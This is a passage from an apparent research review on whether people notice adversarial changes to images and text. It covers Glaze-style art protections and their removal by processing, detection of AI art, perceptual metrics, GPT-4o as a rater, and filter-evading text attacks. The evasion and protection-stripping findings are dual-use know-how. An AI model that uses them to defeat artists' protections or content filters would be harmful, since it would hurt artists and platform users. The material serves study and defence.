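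In a pilot study, the answers were barely better than random. The researchers then added practice questions and control pairs with known answers, and kept only workers who got at least 80% of the control pairs right. They would have preferred artists as judges, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools.

The researchers also used existing image software to process the protected pictures in four ways before training. The table gives the results without processing and with the most effective of the four methods.

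| Protection tool | Quality, no processing | Quality, after processing | Style, no processing | Style, after processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% | 45.0% | 21.8% | 44.0% |
| Glaze | 22.2% | 39.4% | 30.8% | 41.6% |
| Mist | 9.0% | 42.8% | 19.4% | 44.2% |

Without processing, all three tools clearly made the imitations worse. They damaged quality more than style, with quality scores 9 to 10 points lower for each tool. Hönig's group say that the two questions gave very similar results and average them in their main analysis. But averaging hides a difference that matters to artists, because ugly pictures in an artist's style do a different kind of harm from attractive pictures in somebody else's style.

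Processing brought every score much closer to 50% and nearly eliminated the gap between the quality and style scores. It also seemed to do little visible damage itself. When workers compared 12 unprotected artworks with their processed versions, they preferred the quality of the processed version exactly half the time. That comparison had only about 60 answers, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

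### How complete was the recovery?

Hönig and colleagues conclude that their best methods produce imitations that are, on average, indistinguishable from those based on unprotected art. Their results for single methods fall a little short of that standard. After processing, all six scores in the table are below 50%. Each score is an average of 500 answers, so guessing would usually give a score within about four or five points of 50%. Glaze's 39.4% for quality is too low to be guessing, so Glaze kept a small protective effect in this test. Anti-DreamBooth's 45.0% is less clear because five people judged each pair and probably tended to agree, which would widen the range that guessing could produce.

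The stronger claim depends on a measure the researchers call "best-of-4". For each picture, they used whichever of the four processing methods people had rated highest. The average scores were 51% to 62%, which suggests that the imitations were at least as good as those from unprotected art. But the researchers appear to have used the same votes to choose the best method and to score it. If so, chance inflates the score. Suppose people preferred each of the four methods 35% of the time, with five independent votes per picture. The highest-rated method for each picture would then score about 57% on average, even though no method was better than the others.

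For Glaze, the four methods averaged 34% on quality, and the best-of-4 score was 56.6%. Luck alone could explain nearly all of this apparent gain. An imitator can still get some practical benefit from trying several methods and keeping the best picture, but measuring that benefit would require new votes on the chosen pictures.

The averages also hide large differences between artists. After processing, the quality score for Glaze-protected art ranged from 12% for one contemporary artist to 56% for Alphonse Mucha and Edward Hopper. Each figure comes from only 50 answers, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide range. The artist with the lowest score was also hard to imitate from unprotected art. Artists can't easily tell in advance how well the protection will work for their style.

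Fame does not seem to explain the differences. With the most effective method in Hönig's study, the average score was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. However, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that an earlier method for removing Glaze had little effect on protected works by artists whose work the generator had not already learned well.

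### Why the two evaluations of Glaze disagree

Hönig's group calculate that the artists' original ratings imply a score of at most 10% for Glaze in the group's own type of comparison. Before any processing, the group found 22.2% for quality and 30.8% for style. They attribute the difference mainly to fine-tuning. The training program that the Glaze team sent them used an older version of the generator than the Glaze paper reported, and it produced poorer imitations even from unprotected art.

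The judges and the questions also differed. Artists worried about imitation judged whether the protection had worked, and any obvious flaw could count as success. Crowd workers had to choose between two imitations and could prefer the protected one even when both were flawed. Crowd workers are probably more like the ordinary buyers an imitator might win over, but artists can better judge whether an imitation captures a style.

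On the Glaze website, the developers reply that the effect of processing varies a good deal between styles and artists. They first tested the method with their own version, and they acknowledge that the code from Hönig's group produces better pictures. They also released Glaze 2.1, which they describe as more resistant. Hönig's user study tested version 1.1.1, so its percentages don't apply to 2.1. But artists can't add the new protection to copies that other people have already downloaded.

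Stronger protection may also be easier to see. Hönig's group compared Glaze versions 1.1.1 and 2.0 on one artist's cartoon-like work and found the changes more visible in the newer version. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) report in *Organic or Diffused* that artists often choose the strongest setting. The 92% who were willing to post altered art in 2023 had seen changes made with a perturbation budget of p = 0.05, and fewer might accept the changes later versions make at the strongest setting.

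Xu and colleagues tried the most effective processing method from Hönig's study on their own protected portraits. They say the protection survived, but they measured this with a computed similarity score. Portraits from the fine-tuned generator scored 83.1 for similarity to the real person without protection and 71.9 with it. Processing raised the score to 77.6, undoing about half of the protection by this measure. The 26 volunteers judged only the altered photographs, so the study does not show whether people would still recognise the person in the generated portraits.

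### Can people tell human art from AI images?

Perturbations can also hide that an image was AI-generated. Someone who wants to sell an AI-generated image as human art could run it through Glaze, which might make AI-image detectors misclassify it. Ha and colleagues, several of whom also developed Glaze, tested whether Glaze would also fool people.

The researchers first compared three groups on unaltered pictures. The groups were 177 crowd workers, 3,803 professional artists who had volunteered through social media, and 13 expert artists whom the researchers knew to be experienced at identifying AI images. The pictures were human artworks in seven styles, from anime to watercolour, and images that five generators had made from captions of such works. Each person saw 20 pictures one at a time and rated them on a five-point scale from human to AI-generated. The researchers excluded "not sure"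 answers.

For the second test, they applied Glaze at medium strength to 100 AI images and 100 human artworks and showed each expert 20 of these images. The table also includes Hive, the commercial detector that did best in the study.

| Who judged | Pictures | Human art called AI | AI images called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Unaltered | 41% | 59% | 0.47 |
| Professional artists | Unaltered | 24% | 75% | 1.38 |
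| Expert artists | Unaltered | 21% | 85% | 1.87 |
| Hive | Unaltered | 0% | 97% | – |
| Expert artists | Glazed | 24% | 91% | 2.06 |
| Hive | Glazed | 4% | 79% | 2.57 |

In the study by Ha's team, crowd workers correctly told human art from AI images 59% of the time, and with this many answers the difference from 50% is unlikely to be chance. The team therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that people who aren't artists can't tell the two apart. The artists did much better, but the researchers had chosen the 13 experts for their skill, as Russell's group had done with readers.

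Glaze raised the share of AI images that the Hive software missed from 3% to 21%. The experts missed 15% of the unaltered AI images and 9% of the Glazed ones, so Glaze did not make them more likely to mistake an AI image for human art.

The drop in the experts' miss rate from 15% for unaltered AI images to 9% for Glazed ones is probably due to chance. The published percentages correspond to 18 misses among 123 unaltered images and 7 among 78 Glazed ones. With so few misses, a difference this large would not be surprising even if Glaze had no effect on the experts.

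If all 13 experts had each judged 20 Glazed pictures, they would have given 260 answers, but the percentages match a total of only 163. Either some experts did not take part in the second test, or the researchers had to leave out many answers, for example because experts were unsure. If they left out unsure answers, Glaze may have made experts less certain without making the counted answers less accurate.

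The clues that experts use may explain why the perturbation didn't mislead them. They looked for mixed drawing materials, hair that flowed in impossible directions, and white paint over dark areas in a supposed watercolour, where real watercolour would be too transparent to show. A faint change to the pixels doesn't remove these clues. Looking for errors also led experts to mistake human art for AI art, because human artists make mistakes too. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, the latch in a window's shadow was slightly out of position, and experts took this as a sign of AI.

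Combining a person with the software improved accuracy only on the Glazed pictures. The researchers paired Hive with one expert for each picture and used the answer of whichever was more confident. On Glazed pictures, the pair was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 87.1% for Hive alone and 84.9% for the expert alone. On unaltered pictures, adding the expert lowered accuracy from 98.0% for Hive alone to 92.2%.

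### Invisible watermarks

Ha and colleagues also describe a way to watermark an AI-generated image by changing the random noise from which the generator starts. The watermark is meant to be invisible, but they did not test whether people can see it.

The studies of protective perturbations don't show how watermarks in the starting noise affect viewers either. Glaze and Xu's method start from a finished picture, which viewers can compare with the altered version. A watermark in the starting noise may change the whole composition, so there may be no matching picture without the watermark. A fair test would mix many images with and without watermarks, made from the same prompts, and compare viewers' ratings of the two groups. Viewers would also have to rate quality, because a watermark could make pictures slightly worse without leaving a mark they could point to.

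## Do automated measures predict what people perceive?

Automated measures usually rank stronger and weaker versions of one attack correctly, but most are poor at predicting which of several different attacks people will notice. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight computed scores for their six unrestricted attacks, the attack that people found most obvious ranked best. Ratings by GPT-4o, a chatbot model from 2024, matched the human ranking much more closely.

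Researchers use automated measures mainly because human studies are slow and expensive. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could rate almost 3,000 altered images for about $5, compared with $293 for a human study of one attack. They also reviewed papers on unrestricted attacks and found that many relied on computed scores alone, and many others did not assess image quality at all. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on image models, lists such scores as the way to evaluate imperceptibility.

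### Pixel distance

The simplest measures add up the changes to the pixel values. The L2 norm, which Gaziv and colleagues used for their limit of 30, is

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

where x is the original, x′ is the altered picture and i runs over all the pixel values. It belongs to a family called p-norms:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_p = \left(\sum_i |x'_i - x_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

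A larger p gives more weight to the biggest changes. At p = ∞, only the biggest change matters, and a perturbation budget limits that change. The 0-norm is a special case that counts how many values changed.

Suppose one attacker changes every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by 8/255 of the full range, and another changes only the values in a 14 by 14 pixel patch, by half the full range. The first attack adds faint grain to the whole picture, while the second leaves a conspicuous blotch covering 0.4% of its area.

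| Measure (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Faint change everywhere | Strong change in a small patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | 150,528 | 588 |
| 1-norm | 4,722 | 294 |
| 2-norm | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| 3-norm | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| ∞-norm | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The two changes are practically equal in the 2-norm. The first is larger in some of the other norms and the second is larger in others, so the choice of norm determines which change counts as larger, regardless of how the pictures look. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), another common score, is just the 2-norm restated on a logarithmic scale, and it is about 30 decibels for both pictures.

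### Adjusting a change until it is just visible

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked people to find the point at which a change to an image becomes visible. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change step by step, with the option to go back. They submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different from the original.

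Each person did this for ten kinds of change to each photograph. Two were adversarial noise, one from the fast gradient sign method and one from a multi-step attack. The other eight moved selected values towards the middle of the scale, in patterns that ranged from a single red value to the whole picture. Four more trials checked attention with a picture that suddenly became very noisy at a fixed step. The researchers kept only the 42 of 68 participants who stopped within two steps of that point in all four.

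If a norm matched perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be equally far from the original by that norm. The table gives medians on the 0–255 scale.

| Photograph and norm | One kind of change | Another kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, 1-norm | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 | Fast gradient sign noise: 1,068,581 |
| Macaw, 2-norm | Multi-step noise: 1,049 | Even loss of contrast: 4,402 |
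| Cat, ∞-norm | Square of 101 by 101 pixels: 12 | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels: 35 |

The noise on the panda had to be about 120 times as large as the scattered dots, measured by the 1-norm, before people saw it. The macaw result shows a different failure, which is that a norm doesn't measure how the changes are arranged and so can't distinguish noise from an even loss of contrast. People noticed adversarial noise when a typical value had changed by about 2 steps, but they noticed an even loss of contrast only at 8 or 9 steps.

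If an attacker changes s values by a steps each, the p-norm is a·s^(1/p). If p-norms predicted visibility, two changes to the same number of values would therefore become noticeable at the same strength, whatever p is. On the cat, changes to 288 red values became noticeable at a median of 62 steps when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. Colour also mattered. On the panda, changing only red in 288 pixels became noticeable at 57.5 steps, while changing all three colours in 96 pixels, which is also 288 values, became noticeable at 31.

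People also noticed a change to a large central square of the panda at 6 steps, but noticed the same change to the whole picture only at 9.5 steps, even though the whole-picture change is larger under every p-norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white animal. This supports the idea that people noticed the ordinary patches in Dutta and Zhang's study because of a visible border.

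Gradient noise on the panda becomes just noticeable at about 4 steps per value. Guo and colleagues show a picture of a robin altered by up to 4/255 and call the change imperceptible. The pictures differ, and Sen's participants could flip back to a weaker version with one key press, which makes small differences much easier to see. The participants' thresholds are probably too low for someone who sees a single picture, but they show that "imperceptible" depends on the viewing conditions even for changes this small.

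Pixel norms remain popular even though their limits as measures of perception are known. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used these norms. They found that a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

The researchers also found that the 3-norm was the least bad of the measures they compared. For each measure, they divided the distance between the altered picture and the original by the distance between the original and a black picture, and they counted a narrower spread of results as better. This favours measures that produce small ratios. For example, if a measure gives ratios from 0.1 to 0.2, squaring it gives ratios from 0.01 to 0.04. The spread is narrower, although the largest ratio is now four times the smallest instead of twice. The 3-norm's result is therefore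 weak evidence that it follows perception better than the 2-norm.

### Structure and learned features

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures in small windows. For each window it multiplies three terms, for brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{xx'}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_{x'}+C_3}$$

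The μs are the average values in the window, the σs with one subscript are standard deviations, the σ with both subscripts is the covariance, and the Cs are small constants that keep the fractions stable. Identical windows score 1.

Unlike pixel norms, the structural similarity index (SSIM) reflects people's greater sensitivity to changes in smooth areas. With the usual constants, random noise of 8 grey levels lowers the score from 1 to about 0.5 on a perfectly flat grey wall, but only to about 0.99 on gravel, where values already vary by 50 levels or so.

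SSIM still failed the test by Sen and colleagues. It gave clearly different scores to two changes to the panda image that were each just noticeable, a loss of contrast and added gradient noise. SSIM's designers meant it to measure quality lost through compression, and adversarial noise looks different from compression artifacts.

LPIPS, the measure inside Glaze, instead runs both pictures through a neural network and compares the network's internal activity. Its developers weighted the comparison to fit people's judgements of which of two distorted pictures looked more like the original. Sen and colleagues did not test LPIPS, but they tried a cruder version, the distance between two pictures in the last hidden layer of a network called Inception V3. When changes to the macaw picture were just noticeable, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for multi-step noise.

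That gap is unsurprising, because the researchers had made the noise to fool Inception V3 itself. An attack disturbs a network's features, so a distance based on those features will exaggerate how different the picture looks. The distance could also understate the difference if an attacker searched for visible changes that leave the features alone. LPIPS draws on several layers and on human judgements, which should help, but it is still a network that someone can attack.

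In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) published 216,000 altered images for testing software that detects AI-generated pictures. They reported average LPIPS and SSIM scores at each perturbation budget. Lower LPIPS and higher SSIM mean less distortion.

| Budget | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

They decline to call even the 8/255 images imperceptible. They argue that a low LPIPS supports a claim of lower measured distortion but does not show that people can't see the change. Zhao's study supports this reading, since participants could tell altered images from originals better than chance at the same budget, although the attack was different.

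The scores rank the three budgets in the expected order, and Zhao's participants also found the larger budget easier to spot. LPIPS or SSIM is probably good enough for choosing between strengths of one attack, but neither gives a cut-off below which a change is invisible. At 8/255, LPIPS had a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so the same budget gave very different scores on different pictures.

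### Scores for whole collections

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of pictures, so it needs no matching pairs. A network turns each picture into a list of features, and the score compares the averages and the spread of the two sets of lists:

$$\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

μ is the average list of feature values for a collection, Σ describes how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting table of numbers. A lower score is supposed to mean greater realism.

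Fazlija and colleagues used this formula with features from a newer network, DINOv2, and called the result the Fréchet distance. They also computed seven other scores. On each of the eight, the best of the six attacks earned five points and the worst earned none, so the highest possible total is 40. The table lists the attacks from least to most visible, measured by the gap between people's ratings of real and altered images. The number of images for each attack follows from its success rate.

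| Attack | Gap in people's ratings | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Pooled points (higher is better) | Altered images, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 1,865 | 17 | 240 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 793 | 11 | 1,270 |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | 1,329 | 21 | 420 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 696 | 21 | 1,340 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 548 | 19 | 910 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 147 | 31 | 2,730 |

NCF, which fills pictures with implausible colour, came first by a wide margin. The Fréchet distance ranked the attacks in almost the reverse of the human order, with a rank correlation of −0.94 (1 means the same order and −1 the opposite). For the pooled points, the correlation is about −0.75.

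Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence that computed scores and human perception diverge. The last column suggests that the number of images explains much of the reversal. The Fréchet distance is too high for small collections, because a few hundred images are too few to estimate how hundreds of features vary together. The researchers used every image each attack produced, from about 240 for AdvPP to 2,730 for NCF, and attacks with more images had lower distances (rank correlation 0.83). The more successful attacks, which supplied more images, also tended to be more visible in this study, so a score that improved with collection size would rank the attacks backwards even if it didn't measure how the images looked.

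A fair comparison would use the same number of images for each attack, made from the same photographs. The closest available substitute is the kernel distance, another of the eight scores, which was designed to avoid this bias. Its rank correlation with the human order is about 0.2. On that evidence, collection scores seem close to useless for predicting visibility, though they may not systematically rank attacks in reverse.

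Colour could also be part of the problem. Developers often train networks such as DINOv2 to produce similar features for recoloured versions of the same picture. Recolouring a lizard red may therefore hardly change the network's features, even though it makes a person suspicious.

### Scores for single pictures

Scores that compare each altered picture with its own original did somewhat better. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, including LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR, against the average human rating of each altered picture. The closest match overall was TOPIQ, a learned score that gives more weight to distortions in the parts of a picture that matter for its content. The last column shows the average number of human ratings per picture.

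| Attack | Best of the 15 scores | Its rank correlation with people | TOPIQ's rank correlation | Ratings per picture, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | TOPIQ | 0.46 | 0.46 | 9 |
| DiffAttack | TOPIQ | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2 |
| cAdv | PieAPP | 0.17 | −0.06 | 3 |
| NCF | PSNR | 0.15 | 0.13 | 2 |
| ACA | TOPIQ | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2 |
| AdvPP | TOPIQ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 |

TOPIQ's correlation with human ratings exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. The correlations are weak partly because an average of two ratings depends heavily on who happened to see the picture, and even a perfect score could not correlate strongly with such noisy averages. This doesn't explain the result for AdvPP, the subtlest of the six attacks. Its pictures had about ten ratings each, yet the best of 15 scores reached a correlation of only 0.10.

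The raters were also judging something different from what these scores measure, which is how far a picture has moved from its original. They never saw the original, and judged whether the picture looked modified. If an attack turns a red car into an equally believable blue one, the distance is large but nobody becomes suspicious. ACA, which often redraws the whole picture, had the worst average TOPIQ score of the six attacks, but only AdvPP was less visible to people.

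Measuring an image's distance from the original is more relevant when viewers can compare the two, as when an artist decides whether to post a protected version of a painting. It is the wrong measure for a moderator who sees one unfamiliar picture and has no original to compare it with.

### A chatbot as the rater

Fazlija and colleagues adapted their participants' instructions into a prompt for GPT-4o, which rated each picture separately from −2 to +2 without seeing the original. In the table, an altered picture counts as flagged if its rating was negative.

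| Attack | Flagged by GPT-4o | Gap in GPT-4o's ratings | Gap in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 29% | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 61% | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 89% | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 89% | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 90% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 95% | 3.31 | 2.72 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o works as a rough first check for four attacks but struggles with AdvPP and ACA. Its 29% hit rate for AdvPP understates how well it separates those images from real photographs, because it rarely suspected the real ones. It gave real photographs an average rating of 1.81 and rated 96% of them positively. If the other 4% count as false alarms, its d′ for AdvPP is −0.54 − (−1.73) = 1.19. A comparable figure for people is roughly 0.9, which is their gap of 1.11 divided by the typical spread of 1.2 points.

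GPT-4o was therefore about as good as people at separating AdvPP's pictures from real ones, but like Zhao's participants, it tended not to call pictures modified. Ranking the attacks by the gap also gave nearly the same order as human judgments. The rank correlation was 0.83, far better than for any of the collection scores, though an estimate from six attacks is rough. Researchers who use a chatbot this way should compare its ratings of altered pictures with its ratings of originals instead of counting how many it flags.

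These are averages for each attack, so they don't show whether GPT-4o and people suspected the same pictures. Newer models may also behave quite differently. Chatbots that accept images can themselves be attacked. M-Attack-V2 makes them describe things that aren't in the picture, and an attacker could presumably push one towards answering "definitely real" in the same way.

### Scores for text

For text, the usual measure is embedding similarity, which can miss a changed date or price. It also distinguishes opposites poorly, because words like "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences and so tend to get similar embeddings. Newer variants such as BERTScore match the texts word by word, using embeddings that depend on context. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) cites earlier research in which BERTScore and similar measures correlated only weakly with human judgements of long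 answers.

One group of researchers tried to predict which of two answers to a question people prefer. They gathered 1.3 million such choices from existing collections and tested several predictors on a sample. GPT-4o's picks matched people's choices 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A simple statistical model that combined nine scores for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy reached 68%.

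In that simple model, coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). The score from LanguageTool, the grammar checker, contributed almost nothing (−0.04). The researchers suggest that the two answers may rarely differ in grammar. For adversarial texts, the checker also finds far fewer errors than readers report.

Jahan and colleagues then edited the answers with two attacks aimed at a small language model they had trained on the same task. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by a relative 2.6% after TextFooler swapped words and by a relative 10.7% after DeepWordBug introduced misspellings, though the paper's text gives the second drop as 9–10%. The researchers conclude that surface changes easily alter such judges' decisions.

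But they assumed that the edits would leave people's preferences unchanged, and scored GPT-4o against the choices people had made between the unedited answers. That assumption is doubtful, because readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study found that TextFooler only partly preserved meaning, and a person may reasonably prefer the answer without spelling mistakes. If the attack garbled the better answer, some people would also have switched to the other one. The 10.7% could therefore reflect an error by GPT-4o, a preference that people share, or both. Asking people to choose between the edited answers would settle which explanation is right.

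The unedited answers give better evidence that GPT-4o's preferences differ from people's. When they disagreed, GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases. A padded rewrite might therefore score well with GPT-4o and badly with readers.

Another approach is to train a model to predict suspicion. Morris and colleagues suggested training one to classify passages as real or altered, as their human judges did. But such a model may learn to use traces that no reader would notice, in which case its accuracy would be a poor measure of what people perceive. Tonni and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model on people's suspicion ratings, so it predicts the human reaction that attackers and defenders need to know about. However, the ratings covered only four attacks, and fluent rewrites by a current language model may arouse suspicion for other reasons, or not at all.

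### Using scores to screen attacks

An automated score is more useful for rejecting a claim that an attack is imperceptible than for confirming one. GPT-4o's smallest gap was 1.31, more than six times the 0.2 margin that Fazlija and colleagues allowed for people. All six attacks would have failed the same margin on GPT-4o's scores, as they would have with people. The GPT-4o scores would have cost about $16 in total, compared with roughly $1,750 for six human studies. An attack that passed would still need testing on people, since nobody knows how often GPT-4o misses changes that people see.

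Pixel norms, SSIM and LPIPS are useful for the narrower task of keeping one kind of change within a limit that people have already judged acceptable. Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler used limits of this kind and preserved meaning better. People could still pick out its sentences more often than chance, so a limit people set for meaning doesn't guarantee that they won't suspect the text was altered.

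Any score also becomes less reliable once an attack optimises for it. Glaze searches for changes that keep LPIPS low, so a low LPIPS on its output shows mainly that the search worked. Tonni and colleagues built their suspicion model into attacks to produce texts that seem less computer-generated. That is a sensible use of the model, but its scores can't then be used to evaluate those texts, because the attack may have found sentences that exploit its mistakes. Only new human ratings can show whether readers are less suspicious too.

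Fazlija and colleagues have published more than 34,000 human ratings and suggest using them to build a better measure for images. Such a measure would have to predict ratings for attacks missing from its training data, because existing scores vary so much between attacks.

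## Would human checks stop adversarial content in practice?

Human checks would probably stop some adversarial content, but far less than laboratory detection rates suggest. People will not see every item, and when they notice something odd, they may attribute it to a harmless cause.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether people can see the changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 378 readers and concluded that existing text attacks are "impractical in real-world scenarios where humans are involved". Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that many attackers have no reason to hide their changes.

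### Do attackers need to hide their changes?

Someone who posts abuse wants it to get past the filter and wants people to understand it, and Chen and colleagues point out that visibly damaged text can still do both. They therefore prioritize fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and needing few attempts over small changes and good writing. They also object that many published attacks rely on the filter's confidence scores, whereas someone posting on a social network finds out only whether the post went through.

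To imitate such people, they built a simple attack from common tricks such as misspelling words and adding irrelevant filler. Three judges then rated 100 texts for each attack and task on how well each text kept its harmful meaning, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly).

| Attack | Fake product reviews | Abusive messages |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (word substitution) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| TextFooler (word substitution) | 1.71 | 0.87 |
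| DeepWordBug (misspelling, lighter setting) | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| Misspellings and filler | 1.78 | 1.98 |

TextFooler rarely changed whether a review was positive or negative in Dyrmishi's study, but here it removed much of the abuse. An insult often depends on one word, and a supposed synonym may not be offensive. Studies of film reviews may therefore be a poor guide to how well an attack works on abusive messages.

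The simple attack left the abuse almost intact and concealed nothing. In one collection of tweets averaging 14 words, it changed or added about 1,080 characters per tweet, mostly filler. Anyone would notice that, but the attack still got 72% of the tweets past the filter.

The evidence on fake reviews is weaker. The judges rated whether a text was still a fake review, not whether a shopper would believe it, so a garbled review could get the top rating without being persuasive. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read fluently. Their attack also got only 1% of the spam past the filter in one collection of emails and 7% in another. All their filters used BERT, an early language model, so the success rates may not hold for filters that use current models.

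Dyrmishi's group accept that different threats call for different criteria, so much of the dispute comes down to which attacker one has in mind.

Many researchers who build attacks still try to make changes that are hard to notice. *Imperceptible black box adversarial perturbations* (2025) promotes a word-level attack called SCALA for making small changes and few grammatical errors. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses Chen's collection of security tasks, but still scores the altered texts on fluency, grammar and similarity to the original.

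### Who looks at the content?

| Who looks | Example | What would make the attack fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A filter passes a file that no person ever checks | Only a better filter |
| A reader who wants the content | Someone downloads a pirated book | Text too damaged to read |
| A casual reader | A shopper skims a fake review | Lost meaning, or enough oddity to cause distrust |
| A moderator | A user reports an abusive post | A visible breach of the rules |
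| An expert with the original | A picture editor compares a photograph with the photographer's own file | Any difference that the expert notices and cares about |

A moderator who can read an insult will remove it whether or not the spelling looks strange. Dyrmishi argues in a blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, that offensive language that looks altered won't convince moderators, but the attacker's aim is to keep the post out of their queue. Looking natural matters more when a moderator has to decide whether a review or news item is genuine.

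How much abuse human checks stop depends heavily on how many posts moderators see. Suppose that 10,000 altered posts get past a filter and that moderators check a random 2% of everything it passes. Even if they removed 60% of the altered posts they saw, they would stop only 120 of the 10,000, or 1.2%. User complaints would bring more of these posts to moderators, but often only after the victim had read the message.

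Dyrmishi's participants had just learned that a program had altered some of the texts. Ordinary readers, such as shoppers skimming reviews, get no such warning and have no duty to check, so the study's suspicion rate may overstate how often they would recognise an attack. It may also understate how often an attack would fail to persuade them, because a shopper can ignore a confusing review without wondering who altered it.

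An expert with the original has the best chance of finding a change, but attackers don't normally supply the original. Even with a clean version of the picture next to the altered one, the machine-learning specialists in Dutta and Zhang's study rarely picked out patches hidden in busy textures.

### How many altered texts get past readers?

An attacker who needs the reader's trust has to keep the meaning and avoid suspicion in the same text. Dyrmishi's participants gave 71.86% of the altered texts the correct label and did not suspect 39.67% of them. If the two outcomes are independent, the share of texts that achieve both is

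$$0.7186 \times 0.3967 = 0.285$$

or 28.5%. The true share depends on how the two groups of texts overlap. It can't exceed 39.7%, which it would reach if every unsuspected text had also kept its label. At the other extreme, all the texts that lost their label (28.14%) could be among the unsuspected ones, which would leave 39.67 − 28.14, or about 11.5%.

The same calculation for single attacks gives quite different results.

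| Texts | Valid and unsuspected, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| FGA | 45.0% | 37.7% to 53.5% |
| TextFooler | 33.1% | 24.4% to 38.5% |
| CLARE | 24.4% | 0% to 44.1% |
| PSO | 20.0% | 0% to 31.5% |
| All nine attacks | 28.5% | 11.5% to 39.7% |
| Originals | 69.8% | 67.4% to 78.6% |

The true figure for all nine attacks may be a little above 28.5%. Readers were much more suspicious of unclear texts, which are presumably also harder to label correctly, so the two failures probably tend to occur together. Fluent reviews with a reversed meaning, such as many of CLARE's, have the opposite effect. Each participant answered both questions about the same text, so recounting the published answers could give a single number instead of a range.

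The row for originals provides a baseline, since genuine reviews didn't always pass both tests either. Altered reviews passed both about 40% as often as genuine ones. That is a serious loss for the attacker, but it doesn't make the attacks impractical. Someone who sends five altered texts, each with an independent 28.5% chance of passing, would get at least one past its reader 81% of the time.

Attackers can also read the texts before sending them. The study measured the algorithms' output without anyone removing the worst results. An attacker who needs one convincing phishing email could generate twenty and send the best.

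All these percentages apply only to texts that had already fooled the model, so the overall success rate is lower. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real attack success rate" because many texts that fool the model no longer have the original meaning.

### What a reader's suspicion is worth

A computer had altered half of the texts behind Dyrmishi's suspicion rates. On a real platform, altered texts are probably far less common. If p is the share of texts that an attacker has altered, the share of suspected texts that really are altered is

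$$\frac{0.6033\,p}{0.6033\,p + 0.2143\,(1-p)}$$

If 1 text in 100 were altered, readers checking 10,000 texts would suspect 60 of the 100 altered ones and about 2,122 of the 9,900 others, so only 2.8% of the texts they suspected would be altered.

| Share of texts altered | Share of suspicions that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% (as in the study) | 73.8% |
| 10% | 23.8% |
| 1% | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% |

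The readers are equally good at telling altered texts from genuine ones in every row. A false alarm rate of 21% looks tolerable when half the texts are altered, because there are only as many genuine texts to wrongly flag as altered ones to catch. When 99 out of 100 texts are genuine, the same rate produces 35 false alarms for every altered text caught. Moderators who followed up every suspicion would investigate more than a fifth of all texts on the platform.

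They could set a stricter threshold, but at the same sensitivity (a d′ of 1.05) they would miss most of the altered texts. The table again assumes that 1 text in 100 is altered.

| False alarm rate | Altered texts caught | Texts suspected, per 10,000 | Share of suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.4% | 60% | 2,182 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 28% | 523 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 109 | 9.3% |

A reader of this kind isn't useful as the only check, whatever threshold is used. Their suspicion might still help decide which texts deserve a closer look. Some people do far better, such as the expert readers of AI-written articles in Russell and colleagues' study.

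### People miss what they rarely see

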